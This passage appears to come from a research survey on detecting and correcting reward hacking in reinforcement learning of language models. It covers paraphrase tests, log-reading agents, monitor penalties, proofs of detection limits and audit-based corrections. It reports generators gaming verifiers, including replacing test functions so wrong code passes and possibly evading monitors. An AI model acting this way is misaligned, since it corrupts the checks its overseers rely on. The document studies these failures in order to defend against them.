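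$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

Each Δ is the average drop in the verifier's score after that kind of change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method flags an output if G exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 0.6 worked best.

In one of their examples, a judge gave two summaries almost the same score, 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10, while people gave them 7.9 and 5.1. For the better summary, Δ was 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so G is 0.35. For the worse one, which was repetitive but full of bullet points, the figures were 0.31 and −0.12, so G is about 1.6. (The paper states that G can't exceed 1, but it does when the judge prefers the paraphrase.)

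The method depends on the new versions keeping the original meaning. Akter and colleagues check this with two language-processing models, and people agreed the meaning was the same in 87% of a sample. When a reformatted version failed the check, the false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

The approach was first tested on agents in video games and physics simulations, where the equivalent of reformatting is a small change to the environment, such as to a physics parameter. If an agent's high reward then disappears, the agent was probably exploiting a bug in the simulation. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the detector's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7% of the exploitation (its recall).

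Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 labelled examples for language models trained against GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B judges. These figures are probably slightly too high. They match the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, and elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the same examples.

The full system has two other detectors, one that checks whether the reasoning behind correct answers is getting worse and one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. When the researchers trained generators to write summaries that GPT-4 would approve, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The correlation tracker flagged a problem a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Because this tracker needs human ratings, only part of the system's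 performance comes from the training record. Without the rewording test, the system's F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.694.

Precision also depends on how common exploitation is. Nearly a fifth of the labelled examples involved exploitation. If only 2% of outputs did, a detector with 78.6% recall and a 6.2% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 21% of its alarms.

Rewording can also measure how much of a run's gain in reward depends on phrasing. Gupta and Joshi describe such a test from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), in which a generator trained with GRPO against a step-level reward model. When the researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. If training had raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.80, for example, rephrasing would have lowered it to about 0.63. A reward model in the same study had resisted gradient-based attacks, but the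 generator still exploited it. The 43% is an average, so it does not show which outputs are wrong. The other 57% may be real improvement or may come from errors that the reward model accepts in any wording.

### Finding the onset in a training log

It is hard to test whether a detector raises the alarm in time, because in most runs nobody knows when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the flaw themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against a rubric, and the other checks only whether the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The training reward is

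$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Because the researchers record both parts separately, they can see when the generator starts to earn reward from the feature. They date the onset to the first step at which the gap between the reward and the rubric score is large enough and enough of the high-scoring responses have the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common answer.

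The generator, Qwen3-4B, was trained with each of four features on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. It exploited the feature in six of the eight runs, which harmed its ability to follow instructions. On a separate test, it scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with the rubric score alone. After the three runs on the instruction data in which it exploited an added feature, it scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

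| Rewarded feature and dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Self-praise, medical | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Particular format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Particular words, medical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Blessings, medical | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and poor responses contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses. Generators were slower to exploit such features, presumably because learning to answer well made the features rarer. The format was also difficult for this generator to produce. When asked for it directly, the generator produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. After onset, its use of the format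 also grew much more slowly.

The detector in the last column is a language-model agent that reads the log. It sees the step number, prompt, response, total reward and rubric, but not the two parts of the reward. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, and writes code to count how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the step where the feature began to spread and checks the high-scoring responses there.

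Its estimates were wrong by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the format run. Its estimate for that run, step 383, is still within the range of 301 to 443 given by the different thresholds. General-purpose coding agents also detected the exploitation but estimated its onset less accurately. One that used Claude Opus placed the onset in the format run at step 121. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, which suggests that comparing steps matters.

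Wang and colleagues compared these detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without it. Each run also had only one planted feature, which is easy to count once someone suspects it, while a real judge may have several overlapping biases.

### Acting on the alarm

A developer can stop training when a detector finds exploitation, or use the detector's output to change what the generator learns. When Akter and colleagues' system detected exploitation, they lowered the scores of flagged outputs by 20%, switched between judges or filtered the data. People preferred the generator's outputs 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%.

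*Steering RL Training* compares two such interventions in detail. The reward comes from a test program, not a learned verifier, so the paper studies reward hacking in the wider sense. The generator, Qwen3-4B, had to solve programming problems, and its code could replace the function that ran the tests with one that always passed. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Without any intervention, it learned to do this within about 100 steps, and by the end of training it was passing wrong solutions this way 79% of the time.

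The first intervention subtracts a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, from the reward of every output that a monitor flags. The second, screening, removes flagged outputs from the update. The researchers tried both with several monitors, running each combination three times. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking remained under screening because the generator sometimes replaced the test function even when its solution was correct. The monitor did not flag those outputs, so training continued to reinforce replacing the test function.

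The researchers also made the perfect monitor less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts. At 90% accuracy, the generator learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. To see how this can happen, suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and the monitor is wrong about 10% of outputs of every kind. A wrong solution that replaces the tests then earns 0.1 on average, an ordinary wrong solution −0.1, and an ordinary correct one 0.9. If the generator solves fewer than 20% of the problems, its average reward is below 0.1, so training still reinforces replacing the tests. With a penalty of 1.25 points, replacing the tests would earn no more than an ordinary wrong solution.

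Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a monitor prevented hacking. A probe, a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input, was only 80% accurate during training, but no run that used it as a penalty learned to hack. A prompted judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught between 85% and 95% of the hacking. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, though its many false alarms made the generator worse at programming. When the same judge was used for screening, two of three runs learned to hack. If a monitor screens out most of a batch, the few hacks it misses dominate the update.

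Once a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, the monitor becomes part of the verifier and the generator can learn to exploit it too. In the runs where the generator learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run against the prompted judge, which was less accurate on long responses, the responses became unusually long. There were too few runs with hacking to show that the generator had learned to evade the monitors.

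Gupta and Joshi describe a related method that uses the generator's activations directly. It reduces the advantage of outputs that score high on a direction in the activations corresponding to taking shortcuts. The hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### When the wrong share grows

Moya and colleagues consider a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. They divide outputs into three groups: correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but q can rise or fall.

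A rise in q does not necessarily make the generator less accurate. Suppose the verifier accepts p = 50% of outputs and q = 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all outputs are correct. If p rises to 80% and q to 40%, 48% of outputs are correct, so the generator has improved. If q rises to 60% instead, only 32% are correct.

To find when q rises, the researchers describe how training would have to change the generator's parameters to make each group more probable. For each group, let s be the direction of change that raises the logarithm of its total probability fastest. If training follows the exact average update in very small steps, q grows when

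$$(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}) \cdot (s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}} \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

where "wrong" means accepted but wrong. The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. The verifier rewards accepted wrong outputs as much as correct ones, so they influence the update in proportion to how common they are. The more of them there are, the more strongly training favours them.

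The first term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong outputs over correct ones. For example, a generator may learn to write complete, well-organised derivations because the verifier accepts them. If polished wrong derivations then increase in frequency faster than correct ones, leakage is positive. If the generator instead learns to do the arithmetic correctly, leakage is probably negative and can outweigh the bias.

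The smallest example has three possible outputs, one from each group, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and the bias term is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if more than half of the accepted outputs are already wrong. This agrees with the finding in *Wrong the Same Way* that basic policy-gradient training favours the more common of two equally rewarded answers. In a language model, the outputs share parameters, so the threshold can be anywhere and can change during training.

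Simulations of a simple one-step choice problem showed all three possible patterns. When half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it rose along with the reward.

This condition explains how exploitation grows, but a developer can't use it to detect exploitation, because calculating either term requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong.

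### Different truths with the same record

Suppose the prompt asks for a painkiller that is safe for a certain patient. The generator recommends drug A in 50% of its outputs and drug B in 30%, and the verifier accepts both. In the other 20%, the generator declines to answer, and the verifier rejects those outputs. After training, the generator recommends A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The verifier's acceptance rate has risen from 80% to 100%. Whether the generator has improved depends on a fact that is not in the record:

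| Which drug is safe | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 100% |
| Only A | 50% | 80% |
| Only B | 30% | 20% |

All three cases produce the same record. Moya and colleagues prove this one step at a time, relying on the fact that the process never uses the true answer. The generator starts with the same parameters in each case, so with the same random choices, it samples the same output. The fixed verifier then gives the same verdict, so the update and the parameters at the next step are also the same.

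Any alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often whichever drugs are safe. If it goes off in 90% of runs where only B is safe, it also goes off in 90% of runs where both are. Learning that exactly one drug is unsafe would not help identify which. Any method of labelling accepted outputs from the record alone will, under some possible truth, mislabel a given output at least half the time.

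The proof covers everything a developer could calculate from the record, including the generator's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The self-internalization gap is calculated from the generator's probabilities, so it can't separate these cases either. Further queries to the same verifier can't separate them, since its answers would also be the same.

Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit on preventing exploitation. The goal, which they call selective control, is to make accepted wrong outputs rarer without making correct ones rarer. Making the generator recommend B less often achieves this if only A is safe, but has the opposite effect if only B is safe. A method that uses only the record can't guarantee success in both cases. The limit also applies to a KL penalty, which uses no information about correctness.

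These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the truth is, so a detector may still work on some tasks. A pharmacist who read the log would know at once which drug was unsafe, but that knowledge comes from outside the training run. The proofs also assume that the verifier never changes. Retraining it with new correctness labels would add information that the original record didn't have.

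### A correction based on audits

An audit supplies some of the missing information. One trusted label of "unsafe" for drug B rules out two of the three cases in the table. Moya and colleagues use such labels to change the generator's updates directly. Simply adjusting the parameters to make the audited wrong outputs less probable can also make correct outputs less probable, because they depend on the same parameters.

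They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises. Because the verifier accepts all correct outputs, the acceptance rate is the share of outputs that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. If the correction slows the growth of the wrong share without changing the growth of the total, the correct share must grow faster by the same amount. In one of the choice simulations, the unmodified correction at first made both correct outputs and accepted wrong outputs rarer, while the modified one made accepted wrong outputs rarer and correct ones more common.

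The theory also limits the wrong share over time:

$$q(t) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) \;+\; \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it can move the generator away from wrong outputs, and D is the greatest pressure training exerts towards them. With λκ = 1 and D = 0.4, the limit eventually approaches 10%, whatever the wrong share was at the start. The guarantee requires that the audits cover every accepted wrong output the generator might write, and that the correction remain effective throughout. Audits that cover only some of these outputs can still work if reducing the covered outputs also reduces the others.

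The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the verifier would accept a copy of the hint even though it was wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected. They then trained the generator with GRPO for 20 rounds.

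Without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained generator's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output, and 95.2% were correct when they audited a random quarter of them.

The second result is more informative, because a developer who can audit every accepted output already has a perfect verifier and could reward correct outputs directly. But this task was unusually favourable to partial audits, because the generator had one main way to be wrong, and a few labelled examples of copying were informative about the rest. If a generator made many unrelated kinds of error, the audits might miss some of them. A quarter of accepted outputs is also a lot to audit. In a run with nine million outputs, about the size of one pass through the *DeepSeekMath* questions, a verifier that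 accepted half would leave more than a million to audit. Moya and colleagues note that auditing a smaller share makes the correction noisier, and that wrong labels weaken it.

### What the detectors assume

The detectors can work despite these proofs because each adds an assumption about what wrong outputs look like. The rewording test assumes that rewording an answer never changes whether it is correct. So if the verifier accepts an answer but rejects a paraphrase of it, one of the two verdicts must be a mistake. If the verifier also never rejects correct answers, as Moya and colleagues assume, the accepted answer must be wrong, which the record alone could not show. If the verifier accepts every version, the test provides no evidence either way.

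Akter and colleagues tested errors that survive rewording. They collected 150 examples each of confident false claims, agreement with a user's mistakes, and invented citations. The rewording test caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them, compared with 76% of the exploits that depended on format. The tracker that compares the judge's scores with human ratings caught 67% to 71%. The system therefore detected errors of content almost entirely through outside information about quality.

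The log-reading agent depends on exploitation introducing a feature that spreads as the reward rises, and on a language model recognizing that the feature is unrelated to the task. This works for blessings in medical advice. It would probably work less well for the partly complete answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers wrongly credited, because comparing early and late responses might reveal no new feature. Gupta and Joshi report a similar weakness in a detector for programming agents. When the detector could compare ten of an agent's attempts at once, its average F1 score across categories rose from 0.45 to 0.63, but its F1 score for exploits that depended on the meaning of the code stayed between 0 and 0.4.

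The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on labelled examples of the hack it later had to detect, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a different one. Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if some of the verifiers don't share it. Exposure scores require a list of patterns already known to be wrong.

A detector that rests on a plausible assumption can still reduce the number of audits needed to find an error. Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong and the detector has the recall and false-alarm rate that Akter and colleagues report. Auditing 14 flagged outputs would then give a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with 149 outputs chosen at random. But the detector would miss about a fifth of the wrong outputs. These would make up less than 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, so a developer would have to audit about 645 unflagged outputs for the same chance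 of finding one. The missed errors are likely to be those that don't fit the detector's assumption, so a developer who audits only flagged outputs may never find them.
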